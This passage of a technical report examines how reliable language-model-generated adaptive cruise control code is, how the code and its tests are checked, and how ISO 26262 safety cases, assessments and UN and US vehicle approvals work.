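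| Author of the code | C, coding rules | C, architecture rules | C++, coding rules | C++, architecture rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, without extra training | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 32B, trained on AUMOVIO code without near-duplicates | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 |
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

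The figures are average violations per function. In C, every model broke fewer rules than the engineers, but Zinovyeva and colleagues warn against concluding that the generated code is better. Their checker searches the text of the code for patterns, such as a test that a pointer is valid before the function uses it. An engineer may leave out this test because the calling function has already made it, and the checker counts the omission as a violation. The models put such tests everywhere, and their instructions included the checker's rules.

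Unnecessary tests take up memory and make it harder to calculate how long a function can run. In an ACC project, they could also create branches that no input can trigger, and the team would have to justify the resulting gap in coverage.

Zinovyeva and colleagues did not compile the generated functions or check whether they met their requirements, so a function that accelerated towards the vehicle ahead could score zero violations.

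They also gave the assistant to nine AUMOVIO developers for two weeks of normal work. It has separate tools for generating, editing and verifying code, and the verification tool works on any code, including the developers' own. The verification tool received four of ten votes for the most-used tool and the other two received three each, a difference that means little with so few people. In the answers about trust, only one developer said the output always followed the rules. Five chose "most of the time", two "sometimes" and one "never".

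Other studies examine only MISRA compliance. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Copilot. According to Zinovyeva and colleagues, none of them produced code that complied with MISRA C++ by default. *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* describes an experiment in which researchers condensed the long rule texts and tested four models on 26 C++ tasks, with 20 runs per condition.

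Carmakers also use language models to repair code. Woven by Toyota developed a tool called MISRA Copilot with Microsoft. The company says prototypes, such as one for a driver assistance module, often contain many MISRA violations that programmers have to fix before production. Boogerd and Moonen's warning about coding rules applies here too, because any change to working code can introduce a fault. A team that lets a model fix hundreds of violations therefore has to repeat its tests.

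### How often generated ACC code works

Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, from Volvo Cars and two Swedish universities, tested ACC code written by language models in simulation in *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). They had six models write an ACC controller in Python, 20 times each. The instructions described the interface and the function but gave no safe distance or other threshold. In three of the tests, at 120, 80 and 40 km/h, another car cut in 0.4 seconds ahead and immediately braked. Two more tests checked that the ACC did not brake without a reason.

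In 20 attempts each, GPT-4 produced 6 controllers that passed every test, Mistral produced 3 and CodeGemma produced 1. CodeLlama and two DeepSeek models produced none. With so few attempts, the difference between GPT-4 and Mistral could easily be chance. To pass, the code had to run without modification, avoid collisions and leave other functions alone, but it did not have to keep an ISO 15622 time gap or respect the braking limits.

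The failures are more useful than the success rates because the models are now old (the GPT-4 version dates from April 2024). The next table lists some of the faults and the method from Part 6 of ISO 26262 that would be most likely to find each one.

| Fault in the generated code | Effect on an ACC | Likely to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name for a value in the interface | The program does not run | Compilation or a first test |
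| Division by the relative speed | The program crashes when both vehicles are equally fast | Static analysis |
| First car in the list taken as the vehicle ahead | The ACC may follow a car in another lane | Test with several vehicles |
| Safety threshold too low | The ACC reacts too late | Test based on the requirements |

*On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software* (Nouri, Andersson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the model gets one chance to correct its code. A script turns the simulator's log into sentences that give details such as the time and speed of a collision, and sends them to the model with the code. GPT-4 again wrote 6 successful ACC controllers out of 20 at first, and another 5 after correction. Feedback can also make code worse. In a more difficult task, avoiding a collision by changing lanes, 6 of 20 corrections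 produced a program that crashed in at least one scenario. The script detected these cases and kept the better version.

A team that generates many candidate programs and keeps the ones that pass its tests also has to consider how many wrong programs pass by luck. Suppose 30 percent of the candidates are correct and the tests miss 1 wrong program in 20. Of 1,000 candidates, 300 correct ones and 35 wrong ones pass, so about 10 percent of the programs kept are wrong. If only 5 percent of the candidates are correct, which was GPT-4's initial rate for the lane change, 50 correct ones and about 48 wrong ones pass, so about half of the programs kept are wrong. Better models reduce this problem, but a team can only rely on that if it knows how often the model succeeds at the specific task.

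### Invented and confused signals

Vehicle software exchanges data through named signals, and a program that uses the wrong name may read the wrong value or none. In *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking language models to write a simple program that switches off the windscreen wipers when the bonnet is open. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Codex and seven small local models, and gave each several chances to correct its code.

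Given only a one-sentence instruction, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Codex all used nonexistent signals, and none solved the task. Given a list of 20 real signals, they no longer used nonexistent ones but used the wrong wiper signal, whose name differed from the right one by one extra word. When Pavel and colleagues also supplied a code skeleton, GPT-4.1 succeeded after one correction and GPT-4o after two. Codex never succeeded, and the seven local models produced no sensible code with any of the instructions.

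An invented signal is usually easy to find because the program does not run. Confusing one real signal with another is more dangerous. For example, a car might have one signal for the distance to the nearest object and another for the distance to the vehicle that the ACC is following. If the generated code uses the first instead of the second, it compiles and works when the only other vehicle on the road is the one ahead, but it brakes for a lorry in the next lane.

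*LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari et al., 2026) proposes a check for both problems. A language model extracts the signals from the code, and a conventional program looks them up in the car's official catalogue. The model also turns the code into a chain of events, and another program checks their order against a set of rules. In one example, the code makes the car accelerate after detecting a pedestrian, which a rule forbids. In another, the code waits for a lidar to detect the pedestrian, although the car has only a camera.

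The rules give the same result every time, but a language model still writes the chain of events they check. If the model leaves out the faulty step, the rules cannot detect the fault. The demonstration covers three simple emergency braking scenarios, so it does not show how often the model makes such omissions.

### Code with a formal specification

A team can try to prove that generated code meets a formal specification instead of testing it on examples. *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which two versions of GPT wrote C code intended to comply with MISRA. The specification could be written in ordinary text or in ACSL, a notation for stating exactly what a C function must do. *Generating Automotive Code* cites VeCoGen, a tool that uses a language model to produce formally verified C.

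For the limiter, the specification could state that the output never exceeds 2 m/s² and is never positive while the driver presses the brake pedal. A proof tool then checks the code against the specification for every possible input. The tool checks each new version the model writes, so variation between attempts does no harm.

The specification can be incomplete. For example, a function that always brakes at 3.5 m/s² satisfies both statements, so the team would have to add that the limiter passes on a permitted command unchanged. A proof is also much harder for the whole ACC, because its safety depends on how the cars move and how good the sensor data is.

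The survey also covers an approach in which a language model turns text requirements into a Simulink model, and C code is then generated from that model. Engineers can check both the model and the code as they would in conventional model-based development.

### Classifying a language model as a tool

The Part 8 rules on tool impact (TI), error detection (TD) and the resulting tool confidence level (TCL) also apply to a language model. The ratings below are examples for an ASIL C limiter.

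| Use of the language model | Impact | Detection | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the minutes of a planning meeting | TI1 | Any | TCL1 |
| Writes the limiter; engineers write the tests, inspect the code and complete all other checks | TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 |
| Writes the limiter; engineers test it but skip the inspection | TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 |
| Writes the limiter and its tests; engineers only skim both | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |

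Safety engineers disagree about whether the second row is realistic. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post on a system safety mailing list, gives "no" as the "quick answer" to whether code developed by a language model can satisfy safety standards. The discussion is mainly about IEC 61508, the parent standard of ISO 26262, and related standards.

*What Is the Tool Confidence Level?*, by the tool qualification firm Validas, supports a more permissive view, although it concerns tools in general. It explains that a tool needs no formal qualification if the user's existing processes are highly likely to detect all its potential errors. The 11 experts from two carmakers whom Nouri and colleagues interviewed took a similar position on code written by language models. They pointed out that people make comparable mistakes and suggested checking it with the same tests and reviews that companies use today.

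The main argument against qualifying a language model is that its output varies. A team can largely remove the variation between runs by freezing the model and its settings, which is easier with a local model than with an online service that the supplier may change. Sensitivity to how the prompt is written is a greater obstacle. In *Are requirements really all you need?*, Lebioda, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o translate 33 requirements for a car's sensors into simulator settings. When the requirements were in a logical order, 80 percent of the results were completely correct, compared with only 10 percent when the same requirements were in a random order.

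Varying output matters at TCL3, where ISO 26262 highly recommends validating the tool for ASIL C and D. A frozen model could pass a thousand validation tests and still fail on the next set of requirements because someone listed them differently. Validation of a conventional code generator generalises better because the generator translates the same block by the same rule in every diagram. The model itself is therefore very difficult to qualify.

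Varying output does not rule out the other route, because the confidence level depends on whether the team would notice an error, not on whether the tool produces the same output each time. ISO 26262 requires programmers to be competent, but it does not require a company to qualify them as tools either. TD1 is difficult to justify, however, because engineers can compare a code generator's output with an executable model, while for code written from text they have only the requirements and their own understanding of them.

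Independent tests and perhaps a proof could provide enough confidence in a limiter with three rules. But tests of a complete ACC with tracking and prediction can cover only a small part of what might happen, so TD1 would be hard to defend. Separating the complex controller from a simple limiter is therefore useful here too. If the controller's safety requirements are low enough, the team could let a model write it and concentrate their checks on the limiter.

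### When code and tests share a mistake

Having the model that wrote the code also write the unit tests can save a lot of time, but the tests may then repeat mistakes in the code.

Suppose the interface specification defines relative speed as the speed of the vehicle ahead minus the speed of the ACC vehicle. If the vehicle ahead is 4 m/s slower, the radar software sends −4. The language model instead writes both the controller and its test as if a positive number meant the vehicles were getting closer. The clearance is 10 metres too short, as in the first section.

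| Check | Relative speed supplied | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test written by the same model | +4 m/s | −2.1 m/s² | Pass |
| Test written by an engineer from the interface specification | −4 m/s | +1.1 m/s² | Fail |
| Simulation with a separately written radar model | −4 m/s | +1.1 m/s², the car speeds up | Fail |

Code that misinterprets relative speed may satisfy every MISRA rule, and the generated test can still achieve full coverage. Only a check that takes the meaning of relative speed from a different source reveals the error. In Kirchner and Knoll's experiment, the simulator provided such a check, because the monitoring program took the true distances from CARLA rather than from the generated code.

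An example with invented figures shows how much independent testing can help. Suppose a model misinterprets 1 requirement in 50. If an independent tester also misinterprets 1 in 50, and their errors are unrelated, both misinterpret about 1 requirement in 2,500. If the model also writes the tests and repeats its misinterpretation 80% of the time, the tests miss the error in about 1 requirement in 62.

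Zinovyeva and colleagues warn that the model that generates code and the model that checks it can share blind spots, even when they are different models from the same family. They recommend keeping the checker independent and logging the instructions, context and model version for each piece of code. A checker from another supplier may help, but it was probably trained on much of the same public code.

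The tests can also contain mistakes. In Lebioda and colleagues' experiment with sensor requirements, a simple instruction produced settings that met 81 percent of the individual checks on average, but none of the 50 attempts was completely correct. A similar error in an ACC test could place the camera too high or start the vehicle ahead too far away, and the ACC would then pass a test that was easier than the requirement.

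To avoid these problems, engineers can write the expected results before the model writes any code, and keep some tests secret. They should also keep the final tests out of the correction loop. Nouri and colleagues described the traffic scenarios in their correction instructions, which helps the model fix its code, but passing those same scenarios later is then no longer independent evidence.

### The limits of human review

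Most researchers want a person to review generated code, but they disagree about how well this works. Nouri and colleagues cite earlier research in which programmers often failed to understand generated code or judge whether it was correct. Three of the experts they interviewed, all experienced in such reviews, disagreed with that finding, and one found generated code easier to understand than code written by people.

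Readable code can still be wrong. The controller in the example above brakes when the relative speed is positive, and a clear comment explains why. To notice the error, a reviewer has to look up the definition of relative speed in the interface specification. All the interviewed experts agreed that language models misinterpret specialised terms, including terms from ISO 21448, so reviewers should check definitions first.

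In *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026) warn that engineers may accept a model's output without enough checking, and may gradually lose the knowledge they need to check it. Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) used STPA, the hazard analysis method that looks for unsafe commands, to examine how people and language models work together in safety-critical projects. They recommend training engineers and validating the output, but add that researchers still need to test whether these measures work in practice.

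Another limit is that models can generate code faster than people can inspect it. In Zinovyeva and colleagues' study, the models took between 15 and 110 seconds to generate a function. If a developer generated one every 30 seconds and each took 20 minutes to inspect carefully, an hour of generation would create 40 hours of inspection. According to Parasoft, a NASA paper found that modern development produces far more AI-written code than people alone can review.

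Nouri and colleagues propose using fast simulations to eliminate candidate programs that crash or collide, so that engineers review only the best of the rest. This saves time, but the reviewers then see mostly code that looks right, which may make them less careful. To counter this, they propose slipping some of the failed programs into the review to see whether the reviewers reject them.

A team could use the same idea to estimate how many faults remain. Suppose it adds 20 known faults to the code and the reviewers find 16 of them, or 80 percent. If they also find 8 genuine faults, the code probably had about 10, so about 2 remain. The estimate assumes that genuine faults are as easy to find as planted ones. A misunderstood requirement is often harder to find than a missing check, so the true number could be higher.

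### Guidance from 2025 and 2026

There is still little guidance specific to vehicle software written by language models. For MISRA C:2025, the MISRA working group moved its guidance on automatically generated code into a separate document. A software tool supplier quoted by eeNews Europe describes such code as "never read or modified by a human". Some rules make no sense for it, such as those against names that people could misread by confusing the letter O with the digit 0.

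Code from a language model does not fit this description if an engineer has to review it, so the rules that make code readable still serve their purpose. Parasoft reaches the same practical conclusion from the 2025 edition and advises developers to require full compliance from AI-generated code, as they would from human-written code.

The next edition of Part 8 of ISO 26262, which contains the rules on software tools, was still a working draft in March 2026. Omnex lists the validation of machine learning among the gaps that the ISO 26262 committees need to address, and mentions training data and changes in a network's behaviour over time. These topics concern neural networks inside the car. ISO/IEC 22440, which is also in preparation, covers neural networks in systems under IEC 61508, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*. Rules for such networks would not automatically determine how to classify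 a language model that writes ordinary C code.

Nouri and colleagues cite the 2021 proposal for the European Union's AI Act in support of human oversight. The proposal's oversight rules apply to high-risk AI systems. An ordinary coding tool is distinct from the system whose software it helps to write, so the citation is weak support for a particular review process under ISO 26262.

Otten and colleagues at the FZI research centre in Karlsruhe suggest rating each use of a language model by its autonomy and by the possible impact of an error. They compare impact with severity in ISO 26262, and autonomy with controllability, because an engineer who checks each result can still correct it. A model that only helps an engineer search documents is a minimal risk. A model that works largely on its own and directly affects control logic is a high risk and needs comprehensive validation and a fallback.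 ACC code would rank near the top of this scale unless engineers kept close control over it. The scheme is a research proposal, so an ACC team that used it would still have to classify the tool under Part 8.

Parasoft agrees with the NASA paper that a language model may help, but that a qualified person must build and approve the final argument that a system is safe, known as the safety case. European companies are already planning for more automation. idw's *Fraunhofer IESE Brings Safety Engineering to Trustworthy AI-Assisted Development of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026) reports that more than 50 partners in the AI4SDV project want AI to support up to 80 percent of engineering tasks in the long term and to reduce errors in the first complete versions of software by more than 30 percent. Jan Reich, who heads safety engineering at the Fraunhofer institute involved, sees little point in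 faster development if the safety case arrives months later. The institute is studying how AI could also help with the safety case, for example by extracting safety knowledge from standards and analysing the effects of a change. If the same model wrote the code and interpreted the standard, a single misreading could affect both the code and the safety case.

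## Who checks compliance, and on what evidence

Under ISO 26262, the company that develops an ACC system has to organise the compliance checks. Part 2 of the standard specifies which checks are needed and how independent the people who carry them out must be. The standard does not require a government agency or a certification company to examine the system.

### Reviews, audit and assessment

Part 2 calls these checks confirmation measures. The trade site 42how lists them for the 2018 edition as confirmation reviews, the functional safety audit and the functional safety assessment.

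In a confirmation review, someone examines a key document to see whether it meets the requirements of ISO 26262. For software, ZVEI lists the relevant parts of the safety plan, safety analyses, safety concept and safety case for this review. Someone reviewing the safety plan might notice, for example, that nobody is responsible for the fault injection tests. In a verification review, engineers check whether the technical content is right. They might notice that the time limit is too long in SW-12, the requirement that the limiter block acceleration after three violations.

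The audit evaluates how the company has implemented the processes that its safety activities require, according to the conference organiser IQPC. An auditor could pick ten changes to the limiter's code and ask for the review record of each. If three records are missing, the process has failed, even if all ten changes are correct.

In the functional safety assessment, an assessor judges whether the ACC as a whole achieves functional safety, drawing on the reviews, the audit and the verification reports. According to ZVEI, "verbal statements are not enough", so an engineer's assurance in a meeting does not count as evidence.

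### How independent the checkers must be

Part 2 defines four levels of independence.

| Level | Who carries out the check |
|---|---|
| I0 | The check is only recommended, but if it takes place, someone other than the author must do it |
| I1 | Someone other than the author |
| I2 | Someone from another team, with a different direct superior |
| I3 | Someone from another department or organisation, independent in management, resources and authority to release the product |

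The required level rises with the ASIL, with one exception.

| Check | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the HARA | I3 | I3 | I3 |
| Review of the safety plan | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Review of the safety case | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Functional safety audit | I0 | I2 | I3 |
| Functional safety assessment | I0 | I2 | I3 |

At ASIL A, the standard requires neither an audit nor an assessment. The HARA review always needs the highest level of independence because an ASIL that is too low relaxes all later requirements, including these checks. In the motorway example, unintended acceleration had ASIL C, so a colleague from another team could assess the ACC. If the team had rated the event as easier to control (C1 instead of C2), the ASIL would be B and the standard would only recommend an assessment.

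The company appoints the assessor, who must be competent but needs no government licence. It can hire an outside firm such as TÜV SÜD, but even at ASIL D an employee from an independent department is enough. Assistants may do part of the assessor's work.

The assessor's report recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. Conditional acceptance means that the assessor is convinced of the item's functional safety despite some open issues, and the report lists what the company still has to do. After a rejection, the company has to correct the problems and repeat the assessment. The person responsible for releasing the car for production, not the assessor, makes the release decision and signs for it.

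### A small safety case for unintended acceleration

The safety case is the main document in this process. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case as a hierarchy of claims, in which the lowest claims rest on evidence such as test results. Engineers often draw it as a diagram, with rectangles for claims and circles for evidence.

Suppose the top claim is "The ACC shall not cause unintended acceleration". "Unintended acceleration" here means an acceleration that lasts long enough to make a collision unavoidable. The definition depends on how long the acceleration lasts because the limiter takes up to 260 milliseconds to stop a wrong command. The argument is that every acceleration request passes through the limiter, so the top claim holds if the following four claims do.

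| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The limiter blocks dangerous acceleration in time | Unit tests of SW-12, coverage report, timing test on the real controller |
| The main controller cannot disturb the limiter | Memory protection settings, fault injection tests |
| The ACC detects a wrong clearance | Test with a frozen radar distance, radar supplier's safety manual |
| The driver can cancel any request with the brake pedal | Test in the car |

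The case also rests on the assumptions that the ACC vehicle approaches the vehicle ahead at no more than 8 m/s when the clearance is 24 metres, and that the engine reduces its torque within 200 milliseconds. Two further assumptions are that the driver starts braking 1.5 seconds after the ACC stops accelerating, and that the road is dry enough for a deceleration of 8 m/s².

### How an assessor finds a gap

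To check the first claim, the assessor follows the links from the safety goal through functional requirements F2 and F3 and technical requirement T-5 to SW-12, and from there to the timing test. The test report gives a limit of 60 milliseconds for detecting the fault, a measured value of 58 milliseconds and the result "passed". However, the report is for software version 3.1, and the car is going into production with version 3.2.

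The list of changes shows that version 3.2 includes the radar update discussed earlier, which delays the clearance value by about 40 milliseconds. The limiter would now detect a violation after about 98 milliseconds, and the car would reach the safe state after about 298, within the 500 allowed, so the car is probably safe. But no test supports the claim for the version on sale, and the 60-millisecond limit no longer holds. The assessor could recommend acceptance on condition that the team repeats the test with version 3.2 and corrects the requirement.

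A weak assumption is harder to spot. Every link can be complete and every test passed, so an assessor who only matched requirements with test reports would miss it. The case, for example, contains no evidence that the closing speed stays below 8 m/s. At 10 m/s, the longest tolerable fault was about 170 milliseconds, which is less time than the limiter and the engine need.

Yu and colleagues describe a review method by Kelly that moves from easy checks to difficult ones. The reviewer first identifies the claims and their evidence, then looks for structural errors, such as a claim without support. Next, the reviewer checks whether the wording is clear and complete, and finally challenges the argument itself. The reviewer would probably notice the missing evidence for the closing speed only in this last step, which requires the most knowledge of cars and traffic.

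An argument can look complete and still omit a danger. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, use a small ACC argument as an illustration and note that it omits "mode confusion", in which the driver is mistaken about what the system is doing. The example above has the same gap. A driver who believes the ACC is in stand-by may be surprised when it accelerates to the set speed, even though every component is working correctly.

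### Claims, certificates and approvals

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, so a claim that an ACC system "complies with ISO 26262" can refer to very different checks. People also confuse such claims with legal approval.

| Statement | Who makes it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Own claim of compliance | The company | Whatever the company says it covers |
| Process certificate | A certification company | The company's procedures for developing safe products |
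| Component certificate | A certification company | A named version of a component, under stated conditions of use |
| Vehicle approval | A government authority | A type of vehicle, measured against legal regulations |

A company's own claim of compliance may rest on a rigorous internal assessment or on very little. Comma.ai, for example, states that it observes ISO 26262 guidelines without naming an outside assessor. The claim may also cover only part of the product. BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety management of functional safety*, which reproduces the scope of the first edition, explains that if a system was already in production when the standard appeared, only later modifications had to follow it. An ACC derived from an older design could therefore contain a lot of code that was not developed to ISO 26262.

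A supplier can use a process certificate to show that it has suitable procedures, but auditors must still check the ACC project itself to establish whether the team followed them under deadline pressure.

A component certificate often covers a safety element out of context, such as a processor or operating system. If the certificate assumes an external watchdog circuit and the ACC controller has none, the ACC team cannot rely on the certificate. A processor certified for ASIL D also does not make the whole ACC suitable for ASIL D, because a controller with the swapped sign would run on it without any error.

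### What UN type approval examines

In Europe and many other countries, a manufacturer needs approval for each type of vehicle before selling it. The rules come largely from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The manufacturer submits documents and a sample vehicle to a technical service, which does the testing, and a national authority grants the approval. Other countries that apply the same regulation accept that approval.

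UNECE's *UN Regulation No 13-H* (2023) covers the brakes of passenger cars and light vans. Its Annex 8 applies to complex electronic systems in which one function can override another, and this includes an ACC when it commands the brakes. If a system uses the brakes to achieve a higher-level objective, such as keeping a distance from other traffic, the annex applies only insofar as the system directly affects braking. The technical service therefore has reason to examine what a faulty ACC could do to the brakes, but not whether the ACC follows the right vehicle. Unintended acceleration through the engine, the subject of the safety case above, appears to fall outside the annex.

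The manufacturer must describe the system's functions, its inputs and outputs, the links between its units, the outline of its software, and the methods and tools used to design it. It must also explain how the system remains safe after a fault. The manufacturer keeps the detailed failure analysis, but the technical service may inspect it. Hardware and software must carry a version identification, which must change if a software update alters the relevant function. An inspector could use this identification to find a mismatch like the one between versions 3.1 and 3.2.

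The technical service then tests the system in normal operation, against the manufacturer's specification if no regulation prescribes a test. The authority may also ask for simulated faults. For example, the tester could cut off the wheel speed signal and check that the ACC switches off with a warning, as the failure analysis predicts. Annex 8 does not use ASILs or require a particular test coverage. These checks can reveal that a car does not behave as its documents describe, but they examine the code in much less depth than Part 6 of ISO 26262 requires.

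A revised version, the 02 series of amendments, entered into force on 12 June 2025, according to *UN Regulation No. 13-H*, a page on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. In response to a collision in which a tyre failure led the anti-lock brakes to activate unsafely, the United Kingdom proposed extending the failure analysis to faults in other systems that contribute to the function, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R13-H* (2026). A UN working party adopted an amended version of the proposal in September 2026, and the vote is due in March 2027. As the European Commission (2025) explains, countries then have six months to object, so the change cannot take effect before autumn 2027. For an ACC, such a rule could mean analysing how a fault in the stability control's wheel sensors affects the ACC's braking.

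### Why Regulation 171 does not cover ACC alone

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, does not cover an ACC on its own. It applies to driver control assistance systems, which it defines as systems that assist with both the longitudinal and the lateral motion of the vehicle on a sustained basis, whereas an ACC controls only speed and distance. If the vehicle also has an automatic steering function already approved under Regulation 79, the older steering rules, Regulation 171 applies only if the manufacturer declares that function part of a driver control assistance system.

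Systems that do fall under Regulation 171 face a broader examination than under Regulation 13-H. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety documents, the car is tested on a track and on public roads, and the manufacturer has to monitor the system after sale. The requirements are worded in three ways. "The system shall" is used for requirements that a system can meet reliably, and "shall aim to" for those that circumstances on the road may prevent it from meeting. "Shall be designed to" is used for requirements that an assessor can check more easily by analysing the design than by testing the car.

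The recent amendments do not change the position of ACC. One gives guidance on how authorities exchange information about incidents, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025) records its adoption by 41 votes to none. Countries adopted a larger revision in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). It improves the rules on driver monitoring but also allows more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres that the system starts itself. Norway's representative had been concerned that this might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, according to an earlier GlobalAutoRegs meeting report.

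### Self-certification in the United States

No US authority approves a car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and attaches a label confirming this. These standards have no requirements specific to ACC, and the manufacturer does not have to send NHTSA a safety case.

NHTSA checks cars after they go on sale. It buys and tests some, investigates complaints and can order a recall. It can also demand internal documents, as it did from Ford in the BlueCruise investigation. US officials may see more evidence about an ACC in such an investigation than a European technical service sees before approval, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

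Suppose an engineer has set the limiter's bound to 4 m/s² instead of 2 m/s² at motorway speed. Neither system of approval requires anyone outside the company to find the error before sale. The main safeguard is the confirmation measures of ISO 26262.

### How well reviewers agree

The first difficulty is the amount of material. Yu and colleagues cite a safety case for air traffic control that may exceed 500 pages and refers to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers of such cases have to find the argument before they can criticise it, and may comment mostly on its presentation. They also know less about the system than the people who wrote the case.

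Some methods calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves from ratings of its parts. Diemert and Weber estimate that applying these methods takes 13 to 26 hours for a case with about 350 elements. They assume an average of five minutes to rate each piece of evidence, which is enough to see whether a document has been approved but not to check a timing test. If each of the case's 132 pieces of evidence took an hour, the quickest method would take about 134 hours. In an earlier survey they cite, practitioners named the additional effort as a key barrier to using such methods.

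Two competent reviewers may also judge the same criticism differently. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analyses ratings from an earlier experiment in which the language model GPT-4 wrote 75 challenges to an ACC safety case of 317 elements. Two reviewers rated whether each challenge identified a specific flaw, its location and a good reason for concern. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

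| What the reviewers rated | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The flaw | 0.38 |
| Its location | 0.44 |
| The reason | −0.02 |

The reviewers gave the same rating for the reason in 42 of 75 cases, or 56 percent. Chance alone would have produced 57 percent agreement, because both reviewers gave most challenges the highest rating. Kappa is therefore low partly because the ratings were skewed, and not only because the reviewers disagreed. The experiment measured opinions about criticisms and did not measure how many dangerous gaps a reviewer overlooks. Still, if two people disagree this often about whether a concern is well founded, a company's choice of assessor could affect the verdict.

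Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program on the challenges the reviewers had agreed on, then applied it to the others. They report an average score of 0.84 out of 1, but this appears to count a match with either reviewer as correct. The program scored only 0.43 to 0.56 on the ACC challenges when compared with each reviewer separately. It gave the top rating to 40 of 42 reasons, while one reviewer gave it to 27 and the other to 22, so its ratings are consistent but not much help to an assessor.

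### Language models as reviewers of safety cases

Yu and colleagues had four language models review four cases: two for vehicle software, one for a medical infusion pump and one for the security of a messaging server. They varied the instructions and repeated the runs, producing 960 reviews. One of the researchers rated the reviews from 1 (best) to 5.

Detailed instructions helped a great deal. When GPT-4.1 checked whether the evidence supported the claims, its reviews averaged 3.6 for informativeness with a simple instruction and 1.25 with a step-by-step procedure and an example review (lower is better). In the infusion pump case, DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified that the claim "overinfusion is mitigated" had no evidence and suggested test results that could support it.

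The models sometimes referred to elements that did not exist, and failed to list all duplicate labels even when the instructions asked for them. A conventional program can find duplicate labels and unsupported claims reliably, so a team doesn't need a language model for that. Agreement among the four models about the quality of the cases was close to chance, ranging from −0.16 to 0.15 on a scale similar to kappa.

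Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to refine the reviews. The models they used date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. The researchers could not measure what share of the flaws any model found, because no public collection of safety cases with known flaws exists. Researchers could measure this by removing evidence or falsifying assumptions in a sound ACC safety case, then counting how many of the changes a model detects. They could give human assessors the same case for comparison.

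### Secrecy and the assessor's client

Yu and colleagues attribute the lack of public reference data to commercial and security concerns. Manufacturers withhold safety cases for the same reasons, so car buyers and independent researchers see at most a certificate or an approval mark. Manufacturers can argue that publication would help competitors and attackers, and that authorities can inspect the documents when necessary. This is a good reason to keep source code and network details confidential. It is a weaker reason to withhold hazard ratings and assumptions such as the closing speed of 8 m/s, which outsiders could usefully check and which would help an attacker little.

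The assessor sees the evidence but usually depends on the company that produced it. At level I3, an internal assessor has separate management but the same employer, and a rejection shortly before production starts could cost that employer a lot of money. An outside firm may hope for the next contract, but a certification company that approved dangerous products would damage the reputation its business depends on. Internal assessors often know the technology better. A manufacturer that overruled a written rejection might also have to explain that decision in court.

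An assessor's independence is not enough if they have to rely on the company's account of the facts. NASA, for example, was independent of Toyota but relied on the carmaker's information about the throttle controller's memory, and the plaintiffs' experts later disputed that information. An assessor of the ACC can reduce this risk by choosing which test results to examine, asking for the original measurements and having the team repeat some of the tests.
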